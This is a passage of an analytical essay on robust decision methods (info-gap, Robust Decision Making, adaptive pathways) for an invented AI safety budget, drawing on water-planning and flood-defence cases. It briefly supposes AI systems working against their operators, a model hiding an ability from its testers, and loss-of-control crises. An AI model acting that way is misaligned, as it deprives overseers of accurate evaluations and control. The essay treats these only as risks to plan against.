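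This shortcut fails when several quantities are uncertain and an error in one matters more for some splits than for others. If the funder also doubts the operational return of $3 million per million dollars and expects errors of the same dollar size in both returns, Sniedovich's portfolio formula applies. For a requirement of $250 million, the most robust budget gives alignment 94% if the estimate of p is 1%, but 50% if it is 0.3%. The answer again depends largely on the estimate, and a funder who cannot defend that estimate needs to test its options across the whole range.

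Researchers can sometimes check how a strategy performs in every future they consider possible. Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues compared four climate strategies using info-gap and a method that tests plans across many futures. They considered only 2,662 possible futures, and Sniedovich pointed out in his 2011 review that they could have checked each strategy in all of them.

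## Stress-testing allocations across many futures

In *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), the other method in that comparison, analysts test options in many simulated futures instead of starting from a central estimate. They find where each option fails and revise it. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed RDM around 2000 for long-range policy problems in which forecasts are unreliable.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts RDM with the usual practice, which it calls "predict-then-act". In that practice, analysts agree on a forecast and then recommend the best response to it. This works well when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise the parties may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. In RDM, analysts start with a plan and look for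 the futures in which it would fail. A board that can't agree on p can still do this, because its members only have to agree on which values of p are worth considering.

### The steps of an analysis

The parties to the decision first agree on their goals, the options and the quantities they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions, and record how every option performs. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish an option's failures from its successes, a step called *scenario discovery*. The parties use these findings to compare the options and think of better ones, which the analysts then test in the model. The process repeats until the parties have a plan they are willing to adopt.

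Testing a policy across many model runs doesn't require anyone to believe that any single run is a forecast. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early example by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. They built a model of many separate energy users and kept each assumption within a range that data or theory supported. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent all the plausible ones. Robalino and Lempert varied the five assumptions they found mattered most and calculated each policy's regret.

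They found that a tax with subsidies could beat a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if either new technologies became cheaper as they spread or early users learned something from them. Analysts end this kind of analysis by checking whether changing any assumption they had held fixed would overturn the conclusion. This check takes little work, and a funder could add it to any of the methods described so far.

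RDM analysts call a plan robust if it does fairly well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. They usually measure "fairly well" by regret and let decision-makers set how much regret they can tolerate.

### Twenty futures for the example budget

The example budget is simple enough to test by hand. Suppose p could be 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% or 2%, and alignment spending could have 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 times the effect assumed so far. The five values of p and four multiples combine to give 20 futures. In each future, every $1 million of alignment spending averts 1,000 × p × e million dollars of harm, where e is the multiple.

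| Effectiveness of alignment spending | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.3% | p = 1% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $0.05m | $0.5m | $1.5m | $5m | $10m |
| 1 | $0.1m | $1m | $3m | $10m | $20m |
| 2 | $0.2m | $2m | $6m | $20m | $40m |

Operational spending averts $3 million in harm per million dollars in every future. An all-operations budget therefore has regret wherever the table shows more than $3 million, and an all-alignment budget has regret wherever it shows less. At p = 1% and half effectiveness, for example, alignment would have averted $500 million and operations only $300 million, so the all-operations budget has a regret of $200 million. In every future, an even split has half the regret of the worse pure budget.

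The next table counts the futures in which each budget's regret stays within a tolerable level.

| Tolerable regret | All operations | Even split | All alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| $149 million | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| $150 million | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| $300 million | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Each of the three budgets ranks first at some level of tolerable loss. The even split passes in six more futures when that level rises from $149 million to $150 million, mostly because it loses exactly $150 million whenever alignment research turns out to be useless. The all-alignment budget passes in every future at $300 million because it can lose at most the $300 million in harm that operations would have averted.

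So the tolerable regret determines the result, much as the requirement did in info-gap analysis. A funder can at least give the level a concrete meaning by asking its trustees how much avoidable harm they would accept. It should set the level before anyone counts the passes.

The counts also don't show how badly a budget fails. When the funder tolerates $100 million of regret, all-operations passes in 13 of the 20 futures, more than any other budget. But its largest regret is $3.7 billion, compared with $1.85 billion for the even split and $300 million for all-alignment. If the funder gave the 20 futures equal probabilities, all-operations would avert an average of $300 million of harm, about half the $597 million that all-alignment would avert.

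### Describing where a plan fails

At a tolerable regret of $100 million, all-operations fails in seven futures. In six of them, p is at least 1% and alignment research has at least half its assumed effect. In the seventh, p is 0.3% and the research works twice as well as assumed.

Benjamin Bryant and Lempert judge such regions by two measures in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). *Coverage* is the share of all the plan's failures that fall inside the region. Here it is six out of seven, or 86%. *Density* is the share of futures inside the region in which the plan fails. The plan fails in all six futures in this region, so the density is 100%.

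Raising one measure usually lowers the other. If the funder widens the region to include p = 0.3%, the region captures all seven failures, and coverage rises to 100%. But it then contains nine futures, including two in which the plan passes, so density falls to 78%. A funder that wants a reliable warning would probably prefer the narrower region, while one that mainly fears missing a failure would prefer the wider one.

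With 20 futures, anyone can find these regions by looking at the table. Real studies may have thousands of futures and dozens of uncertain quantities, so analysts use a program. It starts with all the futures in one box and repeatedly trims thin slices from the edges, keeping the cuts that raise the proportion of failures inside. Analysts also try to limit the number of conditions needed to describe a region, because one that takes nine is of little use to decision-makers.

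In the example, the narrower region shows that a high p alone does not make all-operations a mistake. If p were 2% but alignment research achieved nothing, the money would still be better spent on operations. All-alignment fails in 11 futures, and a description nearly as short covers ten of them: either the research has no effect, or p is at most 0.1%. Two trustees who disagree about the budget can use these descriptions to tell whether they disagree about the danger or the research.

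### Weighing the options and revising them

The funder can also use the failure region to work out what it would have to believe to change its mind. Suppose the six futures inside the region are equally likely, and so are the 14 outside it. All-alignment averts an average of $1,750 million inside the region and $102.5 million outside it. It does better on average than all-operations if the funder gives the region more than a 12% chance. The trustees may still disagree, but they only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 12%.

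RAND used the same kind of break-even analysis in an American dispute about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal guarantee for very large losses, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the guarantee's cost to taxpayers under thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay.

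The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both assumed that Congress would pay none of those losses, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that almost any other assumption would have reversed the conclusion. It thus traced a disagreement about the total cost to an assumption about politics that members of Congress were well placed to judge. Congress renewed the guarantee, although it might have done so without the analysis.

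Parties using RDM are also encouraged to look for better options once they know where the present ones fail. In the example, the funder can move some money to alignment without adding any failures. Putting $33.3 million into alignment wastes at most $100 million if the research is useless, so this split passes in the same 13 futures as all-operations. In the seven futures where both fail, its regret is a third smaller than that of all-operations. No fixed split between the two kinds of work passes in more than 13 futures.

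Suppose the funder could also pay for a monitoring programme that catches everyday errors and would catch some systems working against their operators. Assume, again with invented figures, that each $1 million averts $2 million of operational harm and has half as much effect on p as the same spending on alignment research. If the funder put the whole $100 million into monitoring, its regret would be at most $100 million in 15 of the 20 futures. No split between operations and alignment keeps regret that low in as many futures. Monitoring averts less harm than operational spending when p is low and less than alignment research when p is high, but it averts some harm in every future. It wouldn't necessarily have the highest expected value, because if the futures are equally likely it averts $498 million on average, compared with $597 million from spending everything on alignment research.

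The result depends on whether such programmes exist and offer those returns, which the funder would have to investigate. Scenario discovery can help the funder decide what to look for, but someone still has to devise the project.

### A water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale and treats wastewater in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it adopted a 25-year plan to meet rising demand by increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007 the agency revisited the plan with RAND, and Lempert and colleagues describe the full analysis.

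RAND's analysts built a model of the region's water system with six uncertain quantities, including the future climate, the agency's ability to carry out its groundwater and recycling projects, and the cost of imported water. They ran the plan through 200 combinations of assumptions up to 2030 and added up the costs of supplying water and of any shortages. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total was at least 20% above the best-estimate cost, which happened in about 120 of the 200 cases.

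This does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The analysts chose the cases to represent the range of assumptions, and nobody had established how likely each case was. The next step was more informative because it showed that the high costs came from three conditions occurring together:

- rainfall and snowfall decline by 10% or more
- the share of that water reaching the region's aquifers drops by 3% or more
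- climate change reduces imported supplies by more than the agency expected

If only one or two of these happened, the plan should do reasonably well. The agency could therefore set aside many of the futures that had looked threatening and concentrate on preparing for one combination.

The analysts then compared the fixed plan with adaptive versions, in which the agency would check projected supply against projected demand every five years and take further action if the gap grew past a set size.

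| Plan | Cases with excessive cost, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly updates | About 30 |
| 2005 plan with updates, plus early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years | 25 |

Most of the improvement came from checking and updating, with no change to what the agency did first. Starting every available improvement at once would have removed nearly all the remaining failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out. The agency chose the version with 25 failures. The analysts lacked good cost data and had ranked the plans by difficulty instead, so the choice rested partly on the managers' judgement of what they could carry out.

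According to Lempert and colleagues, the process also won support from customers who doubted that the climate was changing. Under the plan, the agency would go beyond its scheduled investments only if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. RAND is describing its own work and doesn't compare the result with what the agency would have done otherwise. The customers' reaction is still believable, because they could support the plan without accepting a forecast.

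An alignment funder would find this kind of updating much harder. A water agency can measure its supply every five years and usually has time to respond to a shortage, but nobody can measure p, and a catastrophe could arrive before any review. The funder could monitor whether alignment methods work on current models, but that would show how well they work under test and leave much of the failure region unexamined.

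### RDM and info-gap on the same problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM and info-gap analysis to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions. In their problem, the climate might change abruptly once warming passed an unknown threshold, and policymakers could learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They also differed in the order of analysis, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use of imprecise probabilities.

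The similarity is somewhat reassuring for a planner choosing a method, but it is weak evidence that the recommendations were right. The study applied both methods to the same strategies in the same setting, so a mistake in how it represented the climate could have skewed both sets of recommendations.

An early version of the study stated that neither method strictly ranks options, and that both summarise trade-offs for decision-makers to judge. Sniedovich objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that this misdescribes info-gap. Ben-Haim tells users to prefer the most robust option for a given requirement, and Hall had written much the same elsewhere. Sniedovich also could not check the numerical results, because the payoffs came from a computer program and the paper did not give the formula behind them. He is right that info-gap ranks options once the user has fixed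 the requirement. RDM ranks them too if the user fixes a tolerable regret and counts the passes, as the example shows. With either method, people will mostly argue about the number the user fixes.

*Robust decision making and info-gap decision theory for water resource system planning* (2013) also compares the two methods. It is by Evgenii Matrosov, Ashley Woods and Julien Harou, who had earlier applied info-gap to water supply in the Thames basin.

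In the example budget, the methods produce the same ranking but give a funder very different impressions. Suppose the funder needs to avert $500 million, and its best estimates are a p of 1% and the base effectiveness. All-alignment came first in the info-gap analysis because it tolerated a 29% error in both estimates, compared with 16% for the even split. It also comes first across the 20 futures, averting $500 million in seven of them, compared with five for the even split and none for all-operations. But this most robust option still misses the target in 13 of the 20 futures, which the funder could not tell from the 29% figure.

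Info-gap needs far less work, since the funder can often calculate the tolerable error with a formula. It is the better choice when the estimate is good and the main worry is moderate error, but an estimate of p could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### The case for settling for good enough

One form of *robust satisficing* is to choose the option that does well enough in the most futures, or under the most probability assignments. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is rational. They think the methods are too new to have a useful track record, since people mostly apply them to decisions whose results will take decades to appear. The case for robust satisficing therefore has to rest on argument rather than past results.

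A policy that is best under someone's preferred probabilities may be terrible under others that the evidence also allows. The rules for sets of probabilities do not fully solve this. Mogensen and Thorstad picture the set as a committee in which each member holds one probability assignment. Under Levi's rule and Walley's rule, a single member can keep an option permissible when everyone else opposes it. Maximin depends only on the most pessimistic member, and the weighted mix of best and worst cases depends on two members at most. Under either of these rules, an option that does well for all the moderate members can lose to one that does slightly better for the extreme members.

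Robust satisficing favours the option that is good enough under the most probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The alternative is to choose the option that is best under the most assignments, as in an election where each voter picks only one candidate. The management scholar Martin Starr proposed a rule of that kind, the "domain criterion", in the 1960s.

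When voters can choose only their favourite, an option can lose because it is offered in two similar versions. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy is offered in two versions, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40%. The same could happen in the budget example, where all-operations is the best pure budget in 12 futures and all-alignment in seven, with one tie. If the operational plan came in two versions, each slightly better in six of those 12 futures, all-alignment would have the most first places even though nothing about it had changed. Approval voting avoids this because both operational plans can be approved in the same future.

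This protection from irrelevant options requires a fixed standard of what is good enough. RDM analysts usually use regret, which depends on the other options, so a new proposal can still cause an option that had passed to fail. Lempert and his co-authors defend regret on the grounds that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the protection. They add that an unpreventable catastrophe is still a catastrophe, even though regret would be zero.

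A fixed standard makes sense for a government choosing among policies that could greatly change the danger, but it is less useful to the example funder. If "good enough" meant keeping the annual probability of catastrophe below 0.5%, every budget would pass in the same 12 futures, because $100 million changes p too little to matter. A standard based on harm averted does distinguish the budgets, but which one wins then depends on where the standard is set. The all-operations budget would meet a $250 million standard in all 20 futures and a $500 million standard in none.

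### Do the counts conceal probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is about what it means for a plan to pass in "more" futures. To compare plans this way, the funder must decide how much each future counts. Even equal weights, which look neutral, produce the same ranking as giving every future the same probability and scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. But RDM's users turned to the method because they thought they couldn't justify a single probability distribution.

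The choice of values for p shows how much this matters. The 20 futures used five values, three of them at or below 0.3%. Suppose the analyst had instead spaced them almost evenly, at 0.01%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%.

| Values of p tested | All operations passes | All alignment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 2% | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 0.01%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

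Both rows use the same range of p and a tolerable regret of $100 million. The first set of values resembles the log-uniform spread from the expected-value calculation, and the second resembles the uniform spread. Deciding which futures to run therefore amounts to choosing between those spreads, even if the funder had refused to make that choice.

The analyst may have a defence if they count probability assignments instead of futures. Savage had argued that anyone who puts probabilities on probabilities can average them into a single number. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this holds only if one member of the set is correct and the weights express each member's chance of being the correct one. Someone might think instead that the evidence supports the whole set and no particular member. A weight would then measure how much of the set favours an option, and would not be a probability. Mogensen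 and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade, partly because the RDM literature often calls the probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists.

The defence fails for futures, since exactly one of them will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection "harder to evade" there, and the table above suggests that it succeeds against any funder who decides by the count alone. The objection is much weaker against scenario discovery. All-operations has a regret above $100 million whenever p × e exceeds 0.4%, and that boundary stays the same however many futures the analyst tests on either side of it. A funder can therefore trust the description of where a plan fails more than the number of failures. Coverage and density, however, are proportions of the futures tested, so they would change with the analyst's choice of values, as the count does.

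The second challenge is to explain why anyone should accept a "good enough" plan when a better one is available. RDM's developers cite Herbert Simon, but Simon proposed satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching, because looking for a better option takes time and effort. In RDM, the final choice is among plans that analysts have already compared. Used alone, the "good enough" rule could allow a climate policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both meet the standard in enough futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing as a first test and other grounds to choose among the plans that pass.

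The example funder would need those other grounds to choose among splits with between $0 and $33.3 million in alignment, because they all pass in the same 13 futures. Comparing the sizes of the regrets in the other seven futures would favour $33.3 million, but that goes beyond asking whether each result is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad think the most serious obstacle is that approval voting has only beaten one rival. Other voting methods use fuller rankings and need no threshold, and one of them might be better still.

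### How far AI policy has adopted the method

Governments have used RDM on large decisions outside AI. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) cites the US Bureau of Reclamation, which worked with seven states on water shortages in the Colorado River Basin, and Costa Rica, which tested its commitments under the Paris climate agreement. In AI policy, the method has so far produced proposals and one small pilot.

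*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for these methods in a period when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies similar advice to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). It recommends that policymakers use forecasts to build a range of scenarios instead of treating them as single estimates to optimise around, and that they connect each forecast to a choice it might change.

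*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and leave too little capacity to respond when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each scenario and with what resources. Reviewers could then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Companies might have to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but thinks the next dollar may do more good in preparing a response. That would give the example funder a third use for its money, though the paper offers no figures for comparing it with the other two.

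Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (August 2026) came nearest to a completed analysis in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked which capabilities a government would need in many different AI emergencies. They covered four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each threat, they set out to collect scenarios for all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They then rated each capability on whether it would apply, whether it could be ready in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

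They compared the capabilities under several decision rules. One counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without doing serious harm, and another counted only the most severe scenarios. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only the scenarios in which a capability could stop the crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do this in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. If the agreement among the other rules is reliable, a government could start some preparations before deciding how cautious to be.

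The evidence for that agreement is thin. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings themselves instead of consulting a panel of experts. They say the ranking is tentative and attribute the limited coverage to a shortage of staff time, which a government could fix.

The problem of hidden probabilities would remain even after the government had rated everything. The team gave its scenarios no weights, so each one counts equally. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team kept the more severe ones, which tilts the counts towards capabilities for extreme events. Favouring severe scenarios is reasonable for crisis planning, and the team chose its features in advance so that others could see them. As a warning from earlier practice, the team notes that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios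 used by the US emergency agency involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

The pilot also does not show how to divide a safety budget. It doesn't include costs, so it can't show whether a dollar would do more good if spent on one capability rather than another. The team used ratings instead of a computer model, and did not search for conditions in which a chosen plan fails or revise the plan in response.

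Gan's model of a laboratory's compute is quantitatively closer to RDM, because it tests many allocations under 13 safety technologies, much as RDM tests plans under many futures. But it keeps the assumed danger of unprotected AI fixed, and the obvious next step would be to vary it. The water agency's analysts could base their range of futures on climate projections and aquifer measurements, whereas an AI analyst would have to take much of the range for p from the same surveys and arguments that left it so wide.

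## Setting triggers for change: lessons from flood defence

Flood planners have to cover both well-measured risks and risks without frequency data in a single plan. Gauges have recorded storm surges on some coasts for more than a century, so engineers can estimate how often the water will reach a given height. But nobody has measured the rapid collapse of an ice sheet, which could raise the sea by metres. Dutch and British planners have still found ways to spend sensibly on defences.

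### The height of a Dutch dike

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet seen. The committee that the government appointed after the disaster asked mathematicians for help. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) treated the height of a dike as a spending decision.

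He first needed to know how likely each water level was. The engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had found that at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the yearly chance p that the sea exceeds a height h falls by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre:

p(h) = c × e^(−αh).

After the flood, researchers fitted this curve again, using only the kind of storm that causes the worst surges. With h in metres, they found

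h = 2.03 − 0.75 × log₁₀ p.

On this line, each extra 23 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood, and a 1-in-10,000-year flood reaches 5.03 metres. But reliable records began only in 1888 and covered about 65 years. A 1-in-65-year flood reaches about 3.4 metres on the same line, so the remaining 1.6 metres are extrapolated. Van Dantzig accepted that there were no grounds for assuming the line would hold that far, but he used it because he had nothing better.

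He then weighed the cost of a higher dike against the losses it would prevent. Raising the dike by X metres costs k per metre, plus a fixed sum to start the work. If the sea rises above the dike, it destroys everything behind it, which is worth V. Let p₀ be the present yearly chance of a flood and r the interest rate minus the rate of economic growth. The money needed today to cover all future floods is p₀ × V × e^(−αX) / r. Adding this to the building cost and finding the minimum gives

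X = (1/α) × ln(α × p₀ × V / (r × k)).

Van Dantzig's cautious figures were an α of 2.6 per metre, a p₀ of 0.38%, goods worth 10 billion guilders, an r of 2% and a cost of 42 million guilders per metre. With these, X is 1.83 metres, which would raise a 4.25-metre dike to about 6.1 metres. His full version also allows for the dikes slowly sinking relative to the sea, and doubles V to cover human lives and the upheaval a flood would cause. He thought the responsible authorities should choose this multiplier, because science could not determine it.

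Because of the logarithm, the best dike would be only 89 centimetres higher if the true value of V or p₀ were ten times the estimate. In the example budget, a tenfold change in p can move the whole $100 million. The difference comes from how well each remedy works. An extra metre of dike cuts the chance of a flood by about 93%, whereas $1 million of alignment spending lowers p by a hundredth of 1%.

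Van Dantzig could therefore afford to be cautious. He knew many of his "doubtful constants" only within a range, so he chose the worst realistic value of each, which gave a height of 6.73 metres. He thought this combination too pessimistic and considered about 6 metres safe enough. At 42 million guilders per metre, the extra 73 centimetres would have added about 31 million guilders to the cost of protecting goods worth 10 billion. An alignment funder cannot buy a similar safety margin so cheaply.

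He also doubted whether expected value was the right basis for the decision, since society may not face enough comparable risks for averaging to make sense. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* later pointed out that the calculation covers only water coming over the top, although dikes can fail in other ways. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, reported that the formula was still in use fifty years later, even though it returns the dike to the same flood probability after each investment. A flood destroys more as a country gets richer, so Eijgenraam argues that planners should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range. The acceptable chance of a flood would then fall as wealth grows.

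Dutch law long set flood protection standards by region, from a 1-in-1,250 yearly chance along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 in the most densely populated parts of the west. Since 2017 it has aimed to ensure that, by 2050, nobody living behind a dike faces a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood, whatever the protection costs. The standard is stricter where a breach would kill many people or do great economic damage, and cost-benefit analysis helps to decide how much stricter.

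The law also gives each stretch of dike a signalling value and a less strict lower limit. When the chance of flooding passes the signalling value, the dike's managers must report it so that reinforcement can begin before the dike reaches the limit.

### A sequence instead of a wall

The 1953 flood also struck England and led to the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river in east London. The barrier has operated since 1982 and protects central London against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Its designers expected it to last until 2030, but the Environment Agency, which runs it, later planned to keep it until 2070.

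London's needs after that depend on how much the sea rises. A study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the sea rises by more than 15 metres by 2300. The Thames Estuary 2100 project, which produced its first full plan in 2012, had also tested its options against an extreme scenario known as H++, in which the highest water levels in the estuary rise by about 2.7 metres by 2100. The planners gave H++ no probability. Building for it immediately would probably have wasted billions of pounds, but ignoring it could have left London with a barrier that was too low and hard to replace in time.

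They chose an *adaptive pathway*, a planned sequence of actions in which observed signals determine when to move from one to the next. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a general version of the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop working. For example, a wall of a given height fails at a certain sea level, whatever year the sea reaches it. They then list the actions that could take over and draw the possible routes on a chart that resembles an underground map. They need scenarios only to estimate when each change will come. The best first step is usually one that helps now and leaves most of the later routes open. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that the Dutch government plans its flood protection and water supply this way, and that flood managers in New Zealand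 have used the method for a river whose floods are becoming more frequent.

The present Thames sequence comes from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some defences downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm; choose what will follow the present barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm; have land ready for a new barrier |
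| 2070 | Have the upgraded or new barrier working; raise downstream defences by another 100–150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks that let ships through while it is closed |

Seven options remain for the barrier itself. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits: upgrading it, upgrading it and adding areas to store flood water, and building a new one at either of two sites downstream. Until the agency chooses, it wants rights to the land for every option. It can't justify a second set of gates on current projections, but expects to need them by 2120 whichever option it picks. Both downstream designs would allow it to add them.

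If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the deadlines forward but keeps the same heights. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore agree on the sequence.

Besides stopping storm tides, the barrier reduces flooding in west London when the river is high. In the wet winter of 2013–14, the operators had closed it 43 times by 18 February, 38 of them for river floods, according to Carbon Brief. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average to 50 a year. It plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035 and protect west London in other ways. A laboratory whose safety staff spend every week on everyday incidents could similarly have too little time to prepare for a rarer and much worse event.

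### Working back from the deadline

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a paper on the Thames project, explains how planners set decision points. They identify the threshold at which a defence stops being good enough, estimate when the water will reach it, and subtract the lead time, which is how long the response takes to plan and build:

decision date = date of the threshold − lead time.

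The existing barrier will probably stop giving the required protection in about 2070. Replacing it takes about 30 years, so the agency must choose a replacement by 2040.

The sea keeps rising during those 30 years. How much it rises depends on which hazard the planners are facing.

| Rate of rise | Millimetres a year | Rise during a 30-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at Southend, 1990–2018 | 3.6 | 11 cm |
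| Highest official UK projection, average for 1990–2100 | 10.5 | 31 cm |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, average in a planning exercise | 50 | 150 cm |

The last row comes from an exercise described by Lonsdale and colleagues, in which the ice sheet starts to collapse in 2030 and the sea rises 5 metres over the next century. They thought this highly unlikely but physically possible, and chose a date near enough for participants to imagine the consequences.

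A trigger based on sea level therefore works well for the slow rise that gauges have recorded. It would come far too late for a collapse, because the sea could rise by a metre and a half before a new barrier was working. Planners can also watch the ice, which may show changes before the sea does. They can shorten the lead time by securing land and preparing designs before they know whether they will need them.

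### Have the triggers worked?

The Environment Agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, and the number of people and homes at risk. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. The share of defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, perhaps because they were deteriorating faster than the agency had assumed.

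The number of closures was much less informative, although it was the indicator closest to the barrier's working limit. Annual closures had exceeded ten in only three years since the barrier opened, but reached 50 in 2013–14. Carbon Brief had seen a steady increase in the records up to that winter. By 2020, with almost forty years of data, the agency found no statistically significant increase, because weather and tidal cycles change the number so much from year to year.

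The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for raising upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the choice of a new barrier from 2050 to 2040, although no indicator had crossed its threshold. The agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and recalculated its baseline water levels. It also had a new tool, described by Brand and Haigh, that simulates future barrier closures many times under different tides, storms and river flows, and it had learned that planning the downstream work would take 10 to 15 years instead of five. The largest corrections thus came from better models and more realistic lead times.

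Another correction may already be due. The agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that month that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because the agency is closing the gates more often than it expected. The IET, a British engineering institution, gives the expected cost as at least £20 billion. If the lead time is 30 years, the government would have had to decide in 2020 to have a new barrier by 2050, and would have to decide by 2030 to have one by 2060. The project early on estimated a lead time of 20 to 30 years for a major change, so the government may still have time, but much less than the 2040 deadline suggests.

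The Thames record is good evidence that scheduled reviews can make planners change course decades before a defence fails, but much weaker evidence that triggers get defences built, since most of the construction lies ahead. The IET reported that the updated plan was expected to cost £16 billion and already had a funding gap, and noticing a signal achieves little if nobody has set aside the money to respond.

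### Triggers for the example budget

A safety funder could use the same procedure, starting with a minimum for each side, much as Dutch law guarantees everyone basic protection before adding more where cost-benefit analysis justifies it. The example funder might commit $30 million to operations and $30 million to alignment, and keep $40 million to shift between them.

The minimum should pay for whatever the funder couldn't buy quickly later. For alignment, that means experienced researchers, testing tools and access to models, which are the equivalent of the land beside the Thames. For operations, it means incident reporting, without which the funder would lose its frequency data. With constant returns, the alignment minimum costs $87 million a year in unprevented harm if p is really 0.01%, and the operational minimum costs $510 million a year if p is 2%. With diminishing returns, both figures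 would be smaller.

Next, the funder names the signals that would lead it to move the other $40 million. It can't observe p, so it needs events that would be more common if the danger were higher, or if alignment research worked better or worse than assumed. The signals and amounts below are invented.

| Signal | What it would suggest | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors find that a model hid an ability from its testers | p is higher, and earlier tests were less reliable | Move $20 million to alignment |
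| Methods that worked on last year's models fail on this year's | Present alignment research is less effective | Stop expanding those methods and pay for alternatives |
| Serious errors per million uses rise by a quarter in six months | Operational harm is growing | Move $20 million to operations |

The funder must also decide how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose p can be only 0.01% or 2%. Moving the full $40 million from operations to alignment loses $116 million a year if p is 0.01% and gains $680 million if it is 2%. The move is worthwhile if the funder thinks the higher figure has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If the higher figure were 1% instead, that threshold would rise to about 29%.

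Lead time is the hardest part. Suppose some ability of AI systems becomes dangerous at level C and doubles every D months, and the funder's response takes L months in all. The trigger then has to be at

C / 2^(L/D).

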